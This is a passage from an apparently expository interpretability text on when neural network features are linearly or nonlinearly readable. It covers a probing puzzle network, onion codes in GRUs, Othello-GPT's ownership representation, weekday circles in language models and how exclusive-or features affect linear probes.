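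The quadratic term may add nothing for a concept whose definition doesn't involve a product. Zhu and Khalili trained linear and quadratic probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The linear probe classified 92.9% of test prompts correctly, and the quadratic probes, which had different ranks, classified 88.9% to 94.7% correctly.

### The BlueDot puzzle

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, trained a network with a code like the one in the four-point example for its 2026 contest, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. The network was trained to detect eight features of short texts, and BlueDot announced that one of the network's layers represents seven of them linearly and one in some other way. Contestants had to find the exception and explain it. The measurements below come from three solvers' forum posts, not reviewed papers. Because BlueDot built the network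 for the puzzle, the measurements show that a network can store a feature this way, but not how often networks do so without being made to.

The network first turns a text into 384 numbers with an existing sentence encoder, then passes them through five more layers. The features are "number", "question", "color", "food", "sentiment", "country", "person" and "body part". The layer studied here has 64 dimensions and includes a ReLU.

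One solver fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to each feature in this layer. For seven features, both had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the small network 0.987. Another solver found that linear probes for "country" had an accuracy of 0.99 in the layer before the puzzle layer, 0.43 in the puzzle layer and 0.96 in the layer after it, so the linear code disappears for a single layer and then returns.

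A third solver worked out how the linear code disappears. Before the ReLU, a linear probe could read "country" from 53 of the 64 neurons with an accuracy of 0.981. Those neurons had negative values for nearly every text, so the ReLU set them to zero, erasing that information. On the other 11 neurons, a linear probe had an accuracy of only 0.476. The nonlinear code was also present before the ReLU, since distance from a centre predicted "country" with an accuracy of 0.931 before it and 0.948 after it. If one researcher recorded this layer's activations just before the ReLU and another just after, they would therefore disagree about whether "country" is linear.

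The next layer recovers the feature with units that each respond on one side of a line. The four-point example needs only two of them:

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1).

This sum is 0 at ±1 and 2 at ±3, so a linear probe on the two units' outputs recovers "country" perfectly. A nonlinear probe with a few hidden units can also recover it.

### Three descriptions of the same code

The solvers described the code in the puzzle layer as size on one axis, as a product with "food", and as distance from the centre of a plane.

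The first solver reached the one-axis description by elimination. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average gave an accuracy of 0.495, which rules out a single compact cluster for "country". The length of the activation vector predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.79 when shorter vectors counted as "country". A quadratic probe on the eight directions of greatest variance scored much higher, at 0.973. It had seven negative eigenvalues and one positive. The largest in absolute value, −8.47, was more than three times the next, and its axis had a cosine of 0.87 with the probe vector for "food". The squared projection on that probe vector alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. This result does not come from a correlation between the labels, because "food" and "country" were close to independent in the test data, with between 365 and 386 texts for each of the four combinations.

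The second solver called the code an exclusive-or with "food". This solver took the direction that separates "country" among texts with the same value of "food" and multiplied the reading by the sign of "food", which gave an accuracy of 0.93. The first solver tested whether "country" was the "and", "or" or exclusive-or of any two other features and found a best match of 0.512. That result doesn't contradict the second solver's claim, because the test used the labels and the claim is about the activations. In x = 2s − sc, for example, the axis carries the exclusive-or of the two labels even though they are independent. Fitting a linear probe to the exclusive-or of "food" and "country" would test the claim directly, but neither solver reports doing so.

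In the third description, texts that mention a country lie near the centre of a plane and the others lie farther out. The angle around the centre predicts "food" with an accuracy of 0.983 and "sentiment" with 0.980, but "country" with only 0.463. A small network given only the position in the plane classifies "country" with an accuracy of 0.973. A network given only the position along one axis reaches 0.947, because texts near the centre of the plane also lie near the middle of that axis.

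All three solvers found that texts with a country lie between or inside those without, and all three used a readout of degree two or close to it. The size and product readouts are the same when "food" sets the sign, and the single axis shows one dimension of the plane. The one-axis and product accounts both omit "sentiment" and the second dimension. Adding the second dimension cuts the errors from 5.3% to 2.7%. The product account's accuracy of 0.93 is also below the 0.96 that a small network reached in the same solver's tests. The plane explains more, but repeated fits found somewhat different planes, and the region for "country" is an ellipse whose shape changes with the scaling of the activations.

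None of the solvers shows why the code arose. The first thinks the network was saving space, which is hard to accept because the layer has 64 dimensions and only eight known features. For the same reason, the layer isn't in superposition under the stricter definition. The third solver suspects that BlueDot trained the network specifically to defeat linear probes at this layer, which would also explain why the neighbouring layers are so easy to read. Two of the solvers changed the network's answers about "country" by editing the activations, so the later layers seem to use the code.

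### Onion representations

Ordinary training can also produce a code that relies on magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single activation vector. In the smallest networks, a symbol had much the same direction wherever it occurred, and its magnitude encoded its position. Csordás and colleagues call these layers of different magnitude an onion representation.

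A version with three symbols, each +1 or −1, fits on one axis:

f = s₁ + 0.4 s₂ + 0.16 s₃.

For the sequence +1, −1, +1, f is 0.76, which is positive, so the first symbol is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is −1. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +1. With a scale factor below one half, the later symbols together never outweigh an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with a factor of 0.4, and it learned to repeat the sequences perfectly in all five training runs. The trained GRUs can remove the layers in the same way because each output symbol becomes the next input, so the network can subtract it.

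The paper compares several probes on the activation vector at the end of the input. The "peeling" probe below removes each decoded symbol before decoding the next.

| Dimensions of the GRU | Linear probe | Small neural network | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

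In the smallest networks, the ordinary nonlinear probe fails almost as badly as the linear one, whereas a small neural network easily read "country" in the puzzle network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the activation vector determines the sequence and a large enough network could learn the mapping. But their result clearly shows that a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe can both fail on information that the network uses.

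Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks encode all features as directions. Under the definitions used here, it satisfies linear representation but not linear accessibility. The activation vector is still roughly a sum of representation vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position, and the vectors for the same symbol are nearly parallel but differ in length. In the three-symbol example, the best linear decoder explains 84% of the variance of the first symbol, 13% of the second and 2% of the third. The editing results are consistent with linear representation. To replace one symbol with another, Csordás and colleagues added a vector that depended only on the position and the two symbols, and in the 64-dimensional networks this worked 87% of the time. No such fixed vector exists for "country" in the four-point example, because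 the required vector changes sign with "food".

The onion seems to depend on both a shortage of space and the feedback loop that gives the network its own outputs as inputs. The onion needs only 30 directions, while giving each combination of symbol and position its own direction takes about 300. But when Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs without the feedback loop, the 64-dimensional networks repeated the sequences at least as well, and a linear probe on them scored 0.89, so 64 dimensions were enough for a mostly linear code.

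### Size codes in large language models

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, since large language models also have limited capacity, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists onion representations only for GRUs. The nonlinear codes it lists for language models include circles for weekdays and months and spirals for numbers.

One argument against size codes concerns normalization, the division by length between layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may favour features stored as directions, which survive the division. The argument applies to the length of the whole vector and much less to size along one axis. If the activation vector is (x, 20), where x takes the four values from the example, its length is 20.02 or 20.22, and dividing by it leaves the pattern in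 x almost unchanged.

The same distinction limits what the most direct test so far can show. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activation vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on the original vectors, while probes given only the length performed near chance. This is good evidence that overall length does not encode these concepts, but it does not rule out two features on one axis, because rescaling preserves the relative size of every coordinate. In the puzzle network, length also predicted "country" much less accurately than the squared projection on the "food" axis did.

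The closest thing to a size code in language models comes from research on grammar. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) describes a probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 for models such as BERT, an early transformer. The probe multiplies a word's activation vector f by a matrix B and uses the squared length of the result, ‖Bf‖², to predict how deep the word is in the sentence's grammatical tree. This is a quadratic probe with W = BᵀB, which has no negative eigenvalues. A related version multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by B and uses the squared length of the result to estimate the number of steps between the words in the tree. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies this version to newer language models.

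A good score for such a probe shows that a squared length can predict depth. A weighted sum might predict it too, so linear probes may also be able to detect depth. The score also doesn't show that the models use this encoding. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) finds that the accuracy of syntax probes fails to explain how well language models do on targeted tests of grammar.

Based on the puzzle, a researcher could search more directly by taking the probe vectors of features already known to be linear, centring and squaring the readings along each one, and testing whether the squares predict any feature that linear probes miss. This adds only one number per axis, so it is much less likely to overfit than a full quadratic probe. This search would miss an onion representation, which takes several rounds of decoding and subtraction to read.

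## How the choice of variable makes a representation look linear or nonlinear

In the four-point example, the axis linearly encoded whether "food" and "country" matched, but not "country" itself. A researcher who probes for only one of these variables can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the layer. This happened with Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A similar problem arises with weekdays and months. Language models place them on circles, and researchers have disagreed about whether those circles count as linear.

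### Othello-GPT

Two players, one with black discs and one with white, play Othello on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc and turns over any opposing discs that it encloses in a straight line, so a move can change distant squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 dimensions on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network had not just memorized games.

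Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reached 1.7%. Its lowest error rate on the random network was 25.4%, so the 1.7% was not due to the probe alone.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe detected a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrongly included or missing moves fell from 2.23 without the edit to 0.22 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Edits based on the linear probes did worse than no edit. They concluded that the representation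 "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found another explanation by looking at single neurons. One neuron was active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. This suggested that the network records whose disc is on a square rather than the disc's colour.

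Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this on the same network by changing only the labels. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

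Editing also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square to each layer's activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 that gradient descent reached in the same test. The two papers describe different rules for which moves count as predicted, so their error counts are not comparable.

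### Colour is ownership times turn

The change of labels works because of a simple product. For a square with a disc on it, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

c = o · t.

| Turn, t | Owner, o | Colour, c |
|---|---|---|
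| +1 (black) | +1 (mine) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (black) | −1 (yours) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (white) | +1 (mine) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (white) | −1 (yours) | +1 (black) |

Suppose the layer represents ownership and turn linearly, so that f = o a_o + t a_t. If the data contain only positions with black to move, c equals o and the probe vector for ownership can also be used to read colour, whereas with only white to move, c equals −o and the vector must be negated. Nanda fitted separate colour probes for odd and even moves. As expected from the algebra, both were highly accurate and their directions were nearly opposite.

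Across both turns, the two relationships cancel. The pair (o, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for black discs and (−1, 1) or (1, −1) for white discs. If the four combinations are equally common, the pair averages (0, 0) for both colors. The two classes then have the same average activation vector, so linear probes fail for the same reason as with "country" in the four-point example.

A small nonlinear probe can get around it. For example,

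c = ReLU(o + t) + ReLU(−o − t) − 1,

which needs only two hidden units. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues did something like this, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". He did not test the guess.

The product also explains why the linear colour probes were right three quarters of the time. The error rate that Li and colleagues give for always guessing "empty" implies that about 47% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the colour of the others, getting it right half the time, would be right on 47% + 26.5%, or about 74%, of squares. That is close to the 75% in the first table. The 20.4% error rate that Li and colleagues report is somewhat better, which suggests that colour and turn are not perfectly balanced in practice. The product also explains why the linear edits failed. Turning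 a white disc black requires adding a_o when black is to move and subtracting it when white is, so no fixed "black" direction works in both cases.

Both sets of measurements were therefore correct. Across turns, a linear probe can barely recover colour from this network, but it can recover ownership almost perfectly. The mistake was to infer from the failed colour probes that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Ownership and turn together contain the same information as colour and turn, so a claim that a representation is nonlinear is incomplete unless it names the variable.

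This argument could be abused, because any direction in a layer can be used to define a variable, the reading along that direction, which is linearly readable by construction. Ownership has better support than a variable defined that way. The rules treat both players alike, so a network that represents ownership needs one set of rules for legal moves, while a network that represents colour needs two. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, that attend only to every other move. The edits are the most direct evidence, because changing the network's representation of ownership changes the predicted moves in the right way.

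There is also some evidence that the linear hypothesis was useful for prediction. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Nanda also found the same use of "mine" and "theirs" in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go.

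The board representation does not explain everything that Othello-GPT does. From about move 30, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the first where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the board representation in this part of the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still used it.

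They also give an example in which no variable is clearly the right one. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses the square. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". The rules of Othello point strongly to one choice of variable, but most properties of text have no such rules.

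### Structure shared across the linear probes

Even with the right labels, the linear probes treat the board as 192 unrelated features, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, ask whether the 192 directions can be built from separate vectors for squares and states. They use the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured objects in neural networks. If r_s is the vector for square s and q_c the vector for state c, the whole board is the matrix

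K = the sum over all squares s of r_s q_cᵀ,

where c is the state of square s. The probe learns the vectors r and q, and a linear map that turns the activation vector into K. Its score for state c on square s is r_sᵀ K q_c.

Despite the products, this is still a linear probe. The vectors r and q are fixed after training and K is linear in the activations, so each score is a weighted sum of the activations. The restriction is that all 192 sets of weights must come from shared parts. With 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector, the probe still reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. The weights it implies for each square and state also pointed in nearly the same directions as those of separately trained linear probes. (With 64 numbers per square vector, this is no surprise, because the probe can then simply rewrite the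 separate probes in another form.)

A saving in weights could mean only that the 192 directions lie in a smaller space, without any division into squares and states. To check this, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes with a singular value decomposition, which approximates a matrix with one of lower rank. At rank 80, which takes about as many weights as the tensor-product probe, accuracy was only 85%, and it took rank 120 to reach 99%. The comparison is a little unfair because the tensor-product probe can have a rank of up to 104 (K has 52 × 2 = 104 entries) and was trained for accuracy, while the decomposition only minimizes the difference in weights. A low-rank probe trained directly on the board labels would be a better control.

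The learned square vectors provide separate evidence. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and state, on the same boards. Board distance then explained 24% of the variance, so less than half of the pattern comes from the probe's design and from correlations between squares. With random board states, it explained 3%.

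Edits with the tensor-product probe and edits with linear probes both brought the errors close to zero, though Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edit. They show that a set of linear directions can have a structure that separate probes miss, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and states. However, the researcher has to know in advance which structure to look for.

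Bai and colleagues (2025) found a similar case outside board games, in a small transformer trained to multiply. Linear directions can identify each of the ten digits, and the clusters of activations for the digits form a prism with two pentagonal faces. One face holds the even digits and the other the odd ones, and the position around the pentagon gives the remainder after division by five. Ten yes-or-no probes, one for each digit, could all succeed without revealing this arrangement.

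### Weekdays on a circle

Language models contain such arrangements too. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and inspected the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each form a circle in the correct order. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

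On an ideal circle, day k of the week, counting from Monday as 0, has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Whether a linear probe can read the day from these two numbers depends on what it has to predict. The table assumes that all seven days are equally common and that there is no noise.

| Variable | Best linear R² | Can a linear probe recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine or sine of the angle | 1 | yes, exactly |
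| "Is it Monday?" | 0.33 | yes, with a threshold |
| Number of the day, 0 to 6 | 0.66 | no |

The "Monday" probe measures each representation's projection onto the Monday direction. The projection is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 classifies all seven days correctly despite the low R².

The day number is different because no threshold or change of scale can correct its linear prediction. The best linear prediction is 2.0 for Monday, 0.8 for Tuesday, 1.2 for Wednesday, 3.0 for Thursday, 4.8 for Friday, 5.2 for Saturday and 4.0 for Sunday, which puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Any other direction also puts days out of order, because the position along it rises for half of the circle and falls for the other half. Recovering the day number requires the angle, which is a nonlinear function of both coordinates.

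The day number is also an odd choice of variable, since it jumps from 6 back to 0 and depends on which day starts the week. On the circle, moving two days ahead is the same rotation from every day, and rotations are linear. The cosine and sine are therefore more natural variables for calendar arithmetic than the day number.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles for this purpose. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the same task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

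To edit the day, they reduced the activations at the word "Monday" to their five leading principal components and fitted a linear probe for the cosine and sine. They then set the two readings to the values for another day and the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

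The fitted probe is weak evidence for a circle of weekdays. Seven points differ in at most six independent directions, so a probe with five dimensions could fit about five sixths of the variance of a circle even if the days were arranged at random. Better evidence is that the circles also appear in principal components computed without labels, and that edits work in the plane the sparse autoencoder found. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the fitted plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities), and edits in the autoencoder's plane put it ahead by 2.01. Two layers earlier, edits in the plane fitted at layer 8 did not put the new answer ahead, but edits in the autoencoder's plane still did, by 2.32.

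Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle and recorded which day the model gave as its answer. They conclude that the angle encodes the day. Separately, they found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, which suggests the circle represents time continuously and not just as seven separate labels.

### A test for features that cannot be split

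Any plane has two axes, so one could call the circle two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues distinguish a pair of ordinary features from a feature that is two-dimensional in a stronger sense. They call a feature reducible if shifting and rotating its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each would be an example of parts that are never active together.

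Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they use two scores:

- The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, minimized over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.
- The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to zero along some direction, after a shift.

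A feature that cannot be split has a high separability index and a low mixture index. A circle meets both conditions because, at any rotation, knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine, and no narrow band can contain most of the points. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.48. When Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of autoencoder directions by a combination of the two scores, days of the week came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could not interpret most of the other high-ranking groups, and they do not know whether this is because multidimensional features are rare or because their method misses them.

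The test also depends on how many dimensions a feature occupies. Seven yes-or-no features for the days, each with a direction at right angles to the others, would count as reducible because no two are active together. If a network compresses the same seven features into a plane, they can form a regular heptagon, which would be hard for the test to split. A good score therefore shows that the coordinates in the plane belong together, but not that the network started from one circular variable instead of seven separate ones. Editing in that plane would not distinguish these cases either, because a model that compares the activation with seven fixed directions and picks the highest reading would also respond only to the angle.

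### Presence-coding and value-coding

Prieto and colleagues separate these two origins. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no variable that a linear classifier can recover, such as "this word is 'cat'". A value-coding feature is a real number that a linear probe can recover, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Presence-coding features form a circle only if they occur together in a circular pattern and the layer has to compress them, as in the earlier account of months and word correlations. Value-coding features form a circle or a map because the task requires those numbers, even if nothing in the data is correlated.

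Two small networks were trained to demonstrate value-coding, on data in which each pair of inputs appears only once, so no input occurs with another more often than chance. One network received pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States and learned which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The obvious solution is to store each city's coordinates and subtract one city's from the other's. Linear probes fitted to the network's vectors for some of the cities predicted the coordinates of other cities with an average R² of 0.98.

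The other network added two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and returned the remainder after division by 113. Here the useful variables are sines and cosines, because the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

turns addition around a circle into products of values that the network already has. As expected, the numbers formed circles along the directions for these sines and cosines.

Prieto and colleagues then removed either the directions that encode these values or everything else.

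| What remains | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions make up less than a tenth of the dimensions, so this is strong evidence that the networks compute with them. The R² alone shows only that the coordinates are readable.

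Both definitions fit the points on the circle of weekdays, since a linear classifier can recover "Monday" and a linear probe can recover the cosine. The definitions therefore do not separate the two kinds of feature well. The two kinds differ in where the shape came from. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape matches the pattern in which the features occur together. This works in their networks because they know the training data, but it is harder to do for months in a language model. Word correlations can explain the circle of months, while the edits of Engels and colleagues show that some models use it for arithmetic. Both can be true, since a model could learn the circle from word statistics and later use it to calculate. GPT-2 is consistent with this order, because it has the circles but not the arithmetic.

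### Whether circles refute the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues describe the hypothesis as two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features. They reject only the first. Their replacement is that an activation vector is a sum of features with one *or more* dimensions,

f = the sum over all features i of Vᵢzᵢ,

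where zᵢ is now a short list of numbers and Vᵢ a matrix with one column for each. For weekdays, zᵢ would contain the cosine and the sine. They also require the spaces of different features to be nearly orthogonal.

An early version of "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" started a debate about whether "multidimensional" and "nonlinear" mean the same thing. The published version credits this debate, including a 2024 note by Olah, with producing agreement on the two-part version of the linear representation hypothesis. It accepts that circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, and says that its title refers only to the number of dimensions. That removes much of the disagreement. If the cosine and sine count as two features, f = Az describes the circle exactly, and both features are linearly accessible.

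Prieto and colleagues distinguish the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis from a mathematical version, f = Az, in which representations add up and scale with their features. They argue that the circle of months contradicts neither version, since compression can produce it. But they suspect that value-coding features conflict with the mathematical version. Doubling the vector for a cosine of 0.5 gives the vector for a cosine of 1, which is a different angle and not a stronger version of the same one. Doubling it again gives a cosine of 2, which no angle has.

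Value-coding features are exceptions to the hypothesis if it requires a larger vector to mean that the same property is present more strongly. If a larger vector need only mean a larger value of the variable, they fit, because a city twice as far east of the map's centre adds twice the vector. For circles, scaling both coordinates by the same factor leaves the angle unchanged. In GPT-2, the radius of the weekday circle grows along another direction, which Engels and colleagues call "intensity", so the arrangement looks more like a cone. Scaling a point on such a cone gives the same day at a different strength, as the stricter reading of the hypothesis requires.

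The broader version is less informative because it is easy to satisfy. If an input can belong to only one of seven classes, any seven activation vectors fit f = Az, because each class can have its own column in A. The four-point code for "food" and "country" also becomes linear if each of the four combinations counts as a separate feature. The hypothesis can be tested only when the researcher fixes a list of features and those features occur in combinations that the fit did not include. For example, one could estimate the vectors for "mine" on two Othello squares separately and check whether adding both produces the right moves. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind by editing several squares at once, and the errors stayed close to zero.

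When editing a model, the number of dimensions a representation uses matters more than whether it is called linear or nonlinear. Suppose Monday lies at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Changing only the second coordinate to Wednesday's value gives (1, 0.97), a point outside the circle at an angle of 44 degrees, which is closer to Tuesday than to Monday or Wednesday. A correct edit has to change both coordinates together, even though a linear probe can read each one separately.

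## Linear probes that work on one dataset and fail on another

A linear probe that scores well on held-out data shows that some direction separates the classes in data of that kind, but the same direction may not work on other data. Wide layers make many properties linearly readable at once, including combinations of features, and a probe can rely on any property that matches the labels in its training data. If that property no longer matches the labels in a new dataset, the probe can fall to chance or even rank the inputs in reverse, even though the layer still represents the intended feature linearly.

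### How width makes exclusive-or linear

A layer might store two features a and b, each +1 when present and −1 when absent, as the point (a, b). The four combinations are the corners of a square. The exclusive-or of the two features is true at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where exactly one feature is present, and false at the other two corners. No straight line separates the true corners from the false ones, because both pairs average to the centre of the square.

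If the layer also stores the product as a third coordinate, its representation becomes (a, b, ab). The product is −1 when exactly one feature is present and +1 otherwise, so the plane where the third coordinate is zero separates the two cases without error.

A network need not compute this product on purpose. A single ReLU unit is enough, since at all four corners

ab = 2 ReLU(a + b) − a − b − 1.

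A unit with random weights works almost as well. If it is on at some corners and off at others, its output nearly always contains a multiple of ab, and a linear probe can add up these terms across many units.

Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that in d dimensions a flat boundary can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 points, and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points, provided the points are in general position (in two dimensions, for example, no three on a line). With 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit any labels on about 5,000 texts. Accuracy on held-out texts is better evidence, but the probe could still be using a rule based on exclusive-or, which carries over to new texts as long as they contain the same combinations of features.

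### Exclusive-or in language models

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often linearly represents their exclusive-or as well. Sam Marks thought this very unlikely and ran experiments to refute it, but the results supported Shah's suggestion. Marks reported them in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024).

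Marks used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, half of them true. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. The three features are whether the text starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true. For every exclusive-or of these features he tried, a linear probe had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. This accuracy should be compared with 75% rather than 50%, because a probe for "a or b" already gives the right answer for three of the four combinations of a and b.

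The result is surprising because the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" has no obvious use. Marks also split the statements into negated and plain groups and subtracted each group's average activation vector from its activations. After that, no linear probe could read "not", but probes could still read the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice" and the exclusive-or of "not" and truth.

The width of a random network doesn't seem to explain why probes can read exclusive-ors. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or of the two stayed at the 75% baseline. In a reply, another researcher passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers and found that exclusive-or became readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

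Marks favors the explanation that a trained model computes many features that are slightly more common in one combination of a and b than in the others, and that the probe adds up these weak signals. He admits that near-perfect accuracy would require surprisingly many of them. One reply proposes interference instead. If the same attention heads carry both features, they carry a little less of one when the other is present, so a's effect on the activations depends on b. Another reply suggests that early layers compute many combinations before later layers determine which ones are useful. Shah thinks that both accident and usefulness play a part. Combining things with "not", for instance, is useful because the word reverses the meaning of a sentence.

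Linear probes can clearly read the exclusive-or of two features in some cases, but there is little evidence that they can do so for *arbitrary* features. One commenter tested another model with two features, "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but the best probe for their exclusive-or reached only 75%, the same accuracy as predicting "or". Others found that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

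Readers also objected that some of Marks's scores for the shuffled model were well below 50%. He attributes this to the dataset being small and balanced. For example, if the training statements about India happen to be mostly true, those left for testing are mostly false, so a probe that learns this pattern scores below 50% on them.

### Cross-condition generalisation

Directions for exclusive-or matter even to a researcher who has no interest in them. Suppose the layer stores

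(a, b, s · ab),

where s is the strength of the product relative to the two basic features. A researcher fits a probe for a on texts that all have b = 1. In these texts a and ab are equal, so the data cannot tell them apart, and both logistic regression and the difference of means give the direction (1, 0, s). The reading along it is (1 + s²)a on the training texts. On texts with b = −1, the product has the opposite sign and the reading is (1 − s²)a. If s is below 1, the probe still works there, with a smaller margin. At s = 1 the reading is always zero, and above 1 the probe gets every answer wrong.

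With noise, even a weak product makes the fitted probe less accurate when b changes. If s = 0.5 and each coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, the fitted probe classifies 98.7% of examples correctly in the training condition and 91.0% in the other. A probe along the first coordinate alone would classify 97.7% correctly in both. The fitted probe therefore looks better in the training condition than the first-coordinate probe the researcher wanted, even though it is less accurate in the other condition.

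Neuroscientists test for this by measuring cross-condition generalisation, the accuracy of a linear probe fitted under one condition and scored under another. Bernardi and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with red and blue shapes. A probe learns to distinguish triangles from circles using only red shapes and is then tested only on blue ones. A companion measure, shattering dimensionality, is the average accuracy of ordinary linear probes over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. It is high when linear probes can read many different distinctions from a layer.

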